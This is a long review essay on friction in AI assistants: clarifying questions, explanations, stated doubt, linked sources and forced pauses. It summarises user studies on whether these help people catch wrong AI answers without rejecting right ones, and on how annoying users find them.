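İnan and colleagues also claim that friction helps a model understand what users think. They had five language models read 1,000 MultiWOZ conversations and predict how satisfied the user was, then compared the predictions with people's ratings. The errors tended to be smaller in conversations where a randomly chosen turn contained certain kinds of friction. But the people in these conversations chose when to use friction, so the conversations may have differed in other ways. The analysis also doesn't support the paper's statement that friction makes users more satisfied, because it measured only how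 well models predicted satisfaction.

None of these tests measured overreliance. The researchers could have measured it by having the agent propose correct and incorrect bookings, with and without friction, and recording which ones people accepted.

The agent also had no error estimate for deciding when to interrupt. It followed a general instruction to use friction, and with all three movements it used it in more than half of its booking turns. An agent that asks this often will sometimes question a confident error that it had no reason to doubt, but it will also interrupt many users whose bookings are correct.

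### When a question helps and when it gets in the way

When the students wrote their own frictive replies, they mostly used questions. İnan and colleagues don't count every question as friction, though one could argue for doing so because a speaker can always make an assumption instead of asking. A sentence can also be worded as a question but reveal an assumption, as in "I think the mug is clean?" Context also matters, because almost any remark interrupts someone busy with a physical task, while many remarks in a text conversation don't interrupt anything.

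The line between friction and ordinary booking questions is unclear. The paper defines friction as something that may not be strictly necessary for the task, yet it counts "What area in Cambridge would you like to stay?" as probing, and an agent can hardly book a suitable hotel without knowing the area. The results table gives the ordinary booking agent a friction rate of 0%, but a booking agent would normally ask such questions. The 0% therefore probably means that its prompt contained no instructions about friction.

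A question can help reduce overreliance if it makes the user check something the agent has told her. If the agent asks what her ticket shows under fare type, her answer tests a claim the agent has already made and can help her reject it if it's wrong. Asking which area she prefers can also improve the result, but it only fills a gap in the agent's knowledge and gives her no reason to doubt what the agent has said.

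Questions that ask for missing details are still valuable. Shao and colleagues define friction broadly, as anything that slows the user's progress. In 42% of the Claude.ai conversations where they found it, the user gave too little detail and the model then misread the request. This was the most common source of friction, ahead of failures that began with the model alone (38.6%) or the user alone (19.4%). An early question could have prevented some of these misunderstandings, although the study didn't test that.

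Whether friction helps also depends on its purpose. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) classifies friction by whether it holds back an action or prompts one, and by whether it serves a goal the person already has or raises possibilities she hasn't considered. Together these distinctions give four types, shown here with the paper's examples.

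| | Serves an existing goal | Opens up other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back an action** | Self-control: ChatGPT's notice advising users to check important information | Questioning assumptions: a Grammarly feature that highlights gendered pronouns |
| **Prompts an action** | Stimulating action: Tesla's requirement that drivers hold the wheel during automatic steering | Deprioritising efficiency: a requirement that academic authors explain how they used AI |

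The model helps explain why a reminder can fail. ChatGPT's notice may help someone who already means to check but needs prompting. The traveller didn't suspect there was anything to check, so she needed a question about her assumption. Chen and Schmidt note that people have continued to believe ChatGPT's invented references despite the notice. They attribute this partly to too little friction and partly to how plausible the answers look.

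Chen and Schmidt also warn that more friction isn't inherently better and that people find ways around it. Some Tesla drivers attached weights or oranges to the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand. A user can similarly get around a friction turn by clicking "yes" to every question. Chen and Schmidt ran no experiment, and their model is broad enough to include a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The model can help a designer think about what a question is for, but it can't predict whether the question will work.

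*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) provides some evidence from users. It groups interface frictions into those that ask the user to contribute more, those that restrict access to the answer, and those that change the answer's form. A friction counts as productive if it directs effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's answer. While designing the study, Chen and Gero rejected shaking text and random capital letters because these only made the answers harder to read.

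One of the chatbots tested on 24 people replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises. One participant, who wanted to think critically and write in their own words, found the questions "pretty helpful" because they suggested what to think about. Another already knew what they wanted to argue and needed supporting information, so they found the continued questions frustrating.

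## Do explanations and stated doubt help people notice a wrong answer?

A friction turn can be an explanation instead of a question. If the booking agent had told the traveller "You can get a refund because you have a flexible fare", she might have remembered buying an advance ticket. People who favour explanations hope users will catch errors this way, since a wrong answer often rests on a wrong reason and the user may know something that contradicts it.

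One objection to explanations is that a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing. If an agent's explanation mentions fare types, a traveller who has never heard of them learns only that the agent seems to know about them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared LLM explanations with a search engine as aids to fact-checking. The study's 80 crowdworkers over-relied on the LLM when its explanation was wrong.

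LLMs can argue well for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Users can't count on a false claim sounding weaker than a true one, even when an agent has made an honest mistake and isn't trying to persuade them.

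### Four things called an explanation

Researchers use the word "explanation" for several things an agent can add to its answer, and they don't all work in the same way.

| Addition | What the agent might give the traveller | How it could expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "Flexible fares are refundable until departure." | She notices that her fare isn't flexible |
| Source | A link to the railway's refund rules | She reads that the rules exclude advance fares |
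| Counter-argument | "But a price this low often means an advance fare." | She has a reason to believe the opposite |
| Statement of doubt | "I'm not sure, but I think it's refundable." | She decides to check for herself |

A model's justification gives reasons to think its answer is right, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them took its replies as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer, especially when it listed steps or sources. People who believe this may treat a tidy argument as proof that the model worked carefully.

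### Reasons that make people agree with everything

In early experiments, people made better decisions when they were given explanations, but that doesn't show they got better at spotting the AI's errors. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them defer to it would have raised their scores. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0% by itself.

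*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

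The simplest version with AI help showed people the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other versions added explanations. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. No software at the time could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers adapted explanations of at most two sentences each from a preparation book.

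On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Overall, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so it reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

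Few people seem to have used the explanations to look for errors. The researchers analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of these participants, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues also tested counter-arguments. In one version, the AI gave reasons for its two most likely answers. In the version they called adaptive, it did so only when its confidence was below a threshold. For the reviews, the cases below the threshold were the less confident half, which contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on these uncertain cases when they saw reasons for both answers, so the counter-arguments did act as friction.

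However, it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half, so a person who just became warier would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. Seeing both sides gave people a reason to hesitate, but they still had to work out which side was correct.

### Reasons that make a mistake visible

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit account with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

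The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The highlighted path made no clear difference on the small (10 squares by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes, but on the largest (50 by 50), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. The researchers report a difference of 1.74 on the scale of their statistical model (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a log-odds scale, as some of their other estimates suggest, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were roughly 2 to 16 times higher without the path.

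The highlighted path also raised people's overall accuracy on the large mazes, so they weren't simply rejecting more of the AI's suggestions. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, rejecting its suggestions indiscriminately would have lowered their accuracy.

Later experiments varied how hard the answer was to check and how much people earned for getting it right. When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. When people earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, they accepted fewer wrong exits. Both results support the cost-benefit account of overreliance.

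In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each got about three wrong suggestions. The design would also be hard to copy in an agent. The software had to detect where the path broke the rules to change its colour, and an agent that could detect this in its own answer could correct it instead.

The maze results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues if we compare the effort of checking an answer with the effort of doing the task. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. People took only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so the highlighting could save them little work. It also marked the words behind the AI's verdict, but a person looking for a mistake would need to see what the AI had overlooked. An LSAT question took about a minute, but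 judging a short argument for one of the options requires much the same reasoning as answering the question.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. It argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. Fok also worked on the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and proposed the theory to explain conflicting results, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test.

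The book reviews offer some further support, because explaining the AI's answer there made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. A persuasive explanation is less likely to mislead people who can already see that the answer is wrong.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

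Kim and colleagues tested explanations written in paragraphs, as a chatbot's are, rather than highlighted words or maze paths. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional LLM called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers had prepared its replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each reply came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

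| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Comparing results within each column therefore shows the effect of each addition to the answer more clearly.

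Explanations raised agreement in both columns, as Bansal and colleagues also found. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 28% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 65% when the answer came alone. An explanation can therefore work against friction by satisfying users who might otherwise have asked the question that exposed the error.

Sources moved the two columns in opposite directions, as appropriate reliance requires. They also added friction, increasing the average time spent on a wrong answer from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and supplied sources, 37% of the answers were right among people who opened at least one, compared with 24% among those who opened none. The people who opened links may already have been more careful, and most of them still answered incorrectly.

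The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that invented or irrelevant links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Even with a good link, the user still has to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking an LLM about research papers, which addresses this problem by matching claims in the answer with evidence. If the railway's refund page is several screens long, quoting the sentence about advance fares would help the traveller more than linking to the page.

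Adding an explanation to the sources brought back most of the overreliance. Whether that is a good trade depends on how accurate the AI is. With the explanation, people were 6.5 percentage points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of questions the AI answers correctly, the explanation improves overall accuracy when

6.5 × *a* > 8.7 × (1 − *a*),

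which is true when *a* is above about 57%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. This calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a more accurate AI, which the experiment didn't test. It also gives every mistake equal weight, so sources alone may still be the better choice where a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

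Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The wrong reply to the Brazil question put the country's share of the continent's population at more than two thirds, but the figures it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. As in the mazes, a visible flaw helped people reject wrong answers, but they still accepted most of the answers that their own explanations disproved. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways.

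### Saying "I'm not sure"

A statement of doubt gives the user no evidence about the question itself, but it can make the answer seem worth checking by raising her estimate of the chance of an error. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a separate experiment with the same first author, tested this on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. They could follow its links or search the web themselves.

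In one group, half the replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which replies would express doubt, so wrong replies were no more likely to express it than correct ones.

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI | Correct final answers |
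|---|---|---|
| Replies without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt in half the replies | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt in half the replies | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Because the AI was right half the time, accuracy would not have changed if agreement had fallen equally for right and wrong answers. Agreement must therefore have fallen more for wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the gain to less overreliance.

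Random doubt could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because it sent some of them to look elsewhere. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people reported using their own web search for about 34% of the doubtful replies and 23% of the others. Doubt works as friction here because the user can check the answer. A traveller who can't check because she can't find her ticket would gain much less from hearing that the agent is unsure.

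The benefit also depended on the AI being inaccurate. People without AI help were slightly more accurate than those who saw first-person doubt, and they finished faster than people who saw replies without doubt (1.57 minutes per question instead of 2.13). The doubt mostly reversed the loss of accuracy that the AI had caused. It also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. If the AI were usually right, random doubt would waste more of people's time and might lead them to reject correct answers.

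The results for impersonal doubt went in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. Agreement and accuracy also didn't differ significantly between the first-person and impersonal groups, so we can't conclude that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". Within the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for replies without doubt to 70.9% for replies with it, a larger drop than in the first-person group.

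Stated doubt had a far stronger effect in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, but those players saw only the opening words of each reply. In the medical experiment, participants saw a full answer with references after the doubt, and those who checked an answer and found it correct still counted as agreeing with it.

More recent work suggests that stating doubt doesn't always help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people's confidence in an LLM's replies didn't differ significantly between a baseline version and three that displayed uncertainty at different levels of detail. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidence scores can make people's trust better match an AI's accuracy without improving their decisions. If an agent gives ten answers, each with 70% confidence, a user may correctly expect about three to be wrong without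 knowing which.

### When an error is cheap to detect

The evidence best supports the limited claim that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes an error easy to detect. The user needs something she can compare with the answer, and the comparison has to take much less effort than working out the answer herself. For example, if an agent tells a traveller "I'm treating this as a flexible fare; the type is printed under the price," she knows where to look and what she should find. The explanation "Flexible fares are refundable until departure" is true, but it doesn't help her detect an error because it doesn't prompt her to ask whether she has a flexible fare.

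Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting the path in medium-sized mazes would make checking easier and so reduce overreliance, but they didn't find a reduction. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough for the saving in effort to matter. If so, checking has to become much easier before people change their behaviour, and the theory doesn't specify how much easier.

Sources also seem to have helped some people who never opened them. In the experiment with Theta, people who ignored the links correctly answered 24.2% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. They may have learned something from the web addresses alone. In the medical experiment, one participant described treating a link's title as confirmation of the AI's answer, which is a quick but unreliable check.

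The result that fits the theory least well comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which compared four kinds of help with LSAT questions, where checking an argument is supposed to be hard.

| Help with the LSAT question | Agreement with right AI answers | Wrong AI answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
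| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

LLM explanations did best both at reducing underreliance and at helping people recover from errors. Bansal and colleagues had found that two-sentence explanations had the opposite effect on wrong LSAT answers. An LLM's explanation may show enough of the reasoning for readers to find the faulty step, or it may teach them how to approach the question. Either would mean that a good explanation can make a hard check easier than Fok's theory allows. Even with these explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

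## Do forced pauses and extra effort make people think for themselves?

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the user examines it, and many users don't. Cognitive forcing adds an interface step meant to make people think before they see or accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

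In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They start from the psychological theory that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and only occasionally reason slowly and carefully. In their view, people seldom judge each AI explanation on its merits and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. A forcing step should interrupt this habit.

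But such a step could also reduce overreliance without making anyone think. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh effort against benefit, so they may use less advice if it becomes more tiresome to get. The two explanations predict different results. People who have started to think should reject more wrong answers while still accepting most of the right ones, whereas people who can't be bothered with the extra step should reject more of both.

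### An experiment with pictures of meals

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 American crowdworkers who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, the crowdworkers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrate correctly 75% of the time. Participants could spot its mistakes by comparing its list of ingredients with the picture. If the AI missed the rice, for example, its list would not include rice, and it would suggest replacing an ingredient with little carbohydrate.

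One version of the task had no AI. Two plain versions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- On demand: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

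Each participant used two versions, chosen at random from these six and three exploratory ones.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
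| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing cut overreliance on the first choice by 16 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often. But people without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions, which suggests that people used less of the good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people found the main carbohydrate source roughly 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. That loss of about 5 points is much smaller than the gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong, which looks more like people thinking for themselves than general wariness. The gain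 didn't show up in the overall score because the smaller loss applied to three times as many questions.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, but only some of the participants used each one, so it's unclear whether a 30-second wait works as well as making people choose first.

### Who benefits and who minds

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. But the differences were modest when they compared the forcing designs as a group with plain explanations. On five-point scales, the forcing designs scored 3.72 for trust and plain explanations scored 3.91. For whether people would like to use the system often, the scores were 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64).

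The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. The less people liked or trusted a system, the better they did when it was wrong. The forcing designs may have caused both the lower ratings and the better performance, but people who distrust AI for other reasons would also rate it lower and follow fewer of its mistakes.

The researchers also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Among people who scored high, overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57%. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop wasn't statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who already do well with complex software and people who don't.

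Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Overreliance fell by about 26% of its starting level in both groups. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, both significant increases. The groups differed more clearly on the harder task of getting both choices right, where only the high group improved significantly. But the high group trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations, while the low group rated the two about the same.

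*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two further experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. They over-relied less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw a full one. Explanations again helped people more if they had a high need for cognition. A partial explanation may make users think, but it also leaves out information they could have used to find the error.

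### When friction blocks good advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three kinds of friction on LLM advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 American crowdworkers and kept the answers of 397. Each person answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

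One group saw the ordinary advice, and each of the others saw an altered version:

- Disclaimer: every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify it.
- Highlighting: colour marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability, with pink for those below about 61% and a stronger red for those below about 37%.
- Withheld answer: the advice gave the reasoning without the conclusion. For the LSAT, it argued for an option without stating it, and for the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

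The results below cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any move towards the AI's number counts as using the advice, and advice counts as good if it would have improved the person's first guess.

| Version | LSAT: used good advice | LSAT: resisted bad advice | Jars: used good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
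| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

People resisted bad advice more often with every kind of friction, though not every increase was significant. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of good advice that people used by the share of bad advice they accepted, so someone who follows both equally often scores 1. On the LSAT, the ratio rose from 1.17 with ordinary advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer, the only significant improvement in either task. The researchers conclude that friction reduces overreliance but generally doesn't improve appropriate reliance.

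Even the result for the disclaimer is weak evidence. The researchers tested three kinds of friction in two tasks, which makes six comparisons. If friction had no real effect, at least one comparison would still pass the usual 5% test about a quarter of the time. They also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

But friction may still help in the cases where the results weren't significant. Each group answered only about 200 questions per task, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Withholding the answer on the LSAT produced a ratio of 1.54, close to the disclaimer's, and resistance to bad advice rose by 19 points while use of good advice fell by 8.

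The control group also had some friction, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, a step Buçinca and colleagues had tested as a forcing design. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more friction for people who have already thought about the question. Users who ask a chatbot first may respond differently.

The jar task shows most clearly how friction can block good advice. When the last step of the calculation was missing, people resisted bad advice 28 percentage points more often, but they also used good advice 24 points less often. That is close to what we would expect if people had become less willing to use any advice, good or bad. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people were satisfied with their own guess or thought the calculation wasn't worth finishing.

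A stricter measure makes the result look worse. The weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (AI's answer − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 400, sees reasoning that leads to 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If only weights above 0.5 count as using the advice, people who weren't shown the AI's answer used 45% of the good advice and 45% of the bad, so their reliance didn't depend on its quality. With ordinary advice, the figures were 80% and 61%. However, the change in the ratio wasn't significant, and some people who weren't shown the answer may have tried to follow the advice but got the sum wrong. That group's final guesses were more scattered than those of the other groups, and some had moved past the AI's number or away from it.

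The missing step also slowed people down. Relative to the time they spent on their first guess, they took nearly twice as long over the advice as people who saw the complete calculation. The disclaimer, which worked best on the LSAT, added very little time.

Across all the groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers also rose more after they had followed bad advice or ignored good advice than after they had responded to the advice correctly. An agent therefore can't tell whether friction has worked by asking users how confident they are.

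In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays of advice also left people no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

These experiments used fixed advice, which people could accept or reject but couldn't discuss. Chen and Gero studied friction in conversations with a working chatbot. They drew the three mechanisms in the table below from 73 designs in 24 earlier papers and built two frictions based on each mechanism.

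Twenty-four people each wrote eight passages of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and space exploration. They wrote one passage with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one without AI. After each passage, they rated their workload and sense of ownership over the writing, and at the end of the session they tried to recall what they had written.

| Mechanism | Rule | Rise in ownership (5-point scale) | Significantly better recall? |
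|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting contribution | The prompt needs at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long at most | 1.92 | Yes |
| Eliciting contribution | The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | No |
| Restricting access | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Yes |
| Restricting access | The user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes |
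| Reshaping output | The chatbot writes one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes |
| Reshaping output | The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.00 for ownership, all six kinds of friction significantly increased ownership, workload and the time people took. Five of the six improved recall, but only the one-sentence and question-only chatbots also made people significantly better at recognising a sentence they had written.

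Writing a passage with the ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average. The 20-word rule added 3.41 minutes, and the question-only chatbot added 2.96. People were faster on average with no AI than with any of the frictions, and they also felt more ownership and recalled more of their text (88%, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot). If the only aim is to keep writers involved, telling them to write the passage themselves would work better. Friction in writing is justified only if the chatbot also adds something, such as better arguments or fewer mistakes, but the study didn't assess the quality of the passages.

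The study also did not measure overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong answers. If the chatbot had given a false figure for the cost of nuclear power, a participant could have rewritten the sentence in her own words, felt that it was hers and remembered it perfectly without checking the figure.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely the writing of 47 people resembled an AI's suggestions. They also leave this question open, because they checked the suggestions beforehand and included nothing misleading. They then built an editor that shows writers how much of the AI's text they are reusing. A test with four students suggested that the editor made them more aware of their reuse, but writers who know they have copied a sentence may still not know that it's false.

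### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

Chen and Gero's interviews suggest why similar amounts of effort had such different effects. One participant said the 20-word rule made them think and write more, and that most of the points in the answer came from their own thoughts. Another felt they were writing "things for the sake of writing things". One person met the requirement by adding long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. The software enforced the prompt's length and rejected some kinds of repetition, but it couldn't make people think about what they wrote.

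The two frictions that restricted access created work that had little to do with writing. Holding down four keys took both hands, so one participant couldn't scroll through the reply. Another was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Some people asked for shorter replies they could take in before the text disappeared, and one gave up on the chatbot's text and wrote the passage alone. These frictions can reduce reliance, as Collins and colleagues found with their extra click, but only by making the output harder to use.

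The one-sentence chatbot was better at directing people's effort towards the task. People sent it about six messages per passage, compared with about two for the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked separately for a thesis, a claim, an explanation and evidence, and so had to decide how the argument fitted together.

Effort on the task reduces overreliance only if it gives people evidence about whether the AI is right. Someone who looks at a plate of food before seeing the AI's list of ingredients can notice that one is missing from the list. Holding down four keys provides no evidence about whether the hidden answer is correct.

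This may explain why withholding the answer did less harm on the LSAT than with the jars. A person has to follow an argument to work out which option it supports, and may find the flaw in it while doing so. With the jars, a person could finish the multiplication without learning whether the AI had counted the beans in each layer correctly. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a possible reason.

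During a 30-second pause, a person can form an opinion or just stare at the screen. When Tan and colleagues delayed a chatbot's replies, hardly anyone reported using the time productively. Buçinca and colleagues gave people a picture to study and a definite decision to make while they waited, which may make thinking more likely.

Even a real contribution may not keep the user involved for long. Drafting an answer first brought people's own ideas into the conversation, but the chatbot could then reply with finished prose for them to adopt. Chen and Gero suggest this is one reason recall didn't significantly improve. The traveller with the train ticket could face the same problem if the agent asks what she knows about her fare and then confidently tells her it's refundable. Her earlier answer protects her only if she compares it with the agent's.

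In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that ask for this kind of comparison. Many AI tools now write a plan before acting, and people may scrutinize a plausible plan no more than a plausible answer. In an experiment with 214 people, the AI produced a plan and a draft for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

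The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't increase mental load. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or even harmful. The result for assumption questions is encouraging for agents that act on a user's behalf, because the user can often check a plan's assumptions before the agent does anything. For example, a plan to "cancel the flexible ticket and claim the refund" assumes that the ticket is flexible, which the traveller can check first. But a fall in overreliance could still come partly from general caution, as it did with the jars.

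### Does friction only annoy people?

Friction annoys people. Chen and Gero's participants found every friction more frustrating than the ordinary chatbot. One said of the 15-second limit that "the only use for that would be to frustrate" the user. Another complained that supplying 100 words to get back 50 was a bad trade. Bo and colleagues found that people rated the advice as less helpful with each of their three frictions, and that highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

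Annoyance matters because people can stop using a product they dislike. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, says that users of consumer apps typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, however much the effort improves their decisions. Professionals in fields such as medicine and law may be more willing to accept that effort.

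It doesn't follow that friction does nothing else, because the forcing steps in the experiment with meals also helped some people correct a mistake.

A company that chose its frictions by user ratings could easily keep the wrong one, because the frictions people like best aren't always the ones that work best. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, but people thought questions about changing a step were more helpful. Among Chen and Gero's frictions, drafting an answer first raised frustration least, by about 2.3 points compared with 7.6 for the 20-word rule, but it was the only one that didn't clearly improve recall.

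The experiments don't show whether people would put up with friction in daily life. Buçinca and colleagues, Bo and colleagues, and Chen and Gero all paid their participants and assigned them a version to use, with no rival product to switch to. Even if friction halves overreliance in a 15-minute experiment, it won't help users who turn it off on the first day.

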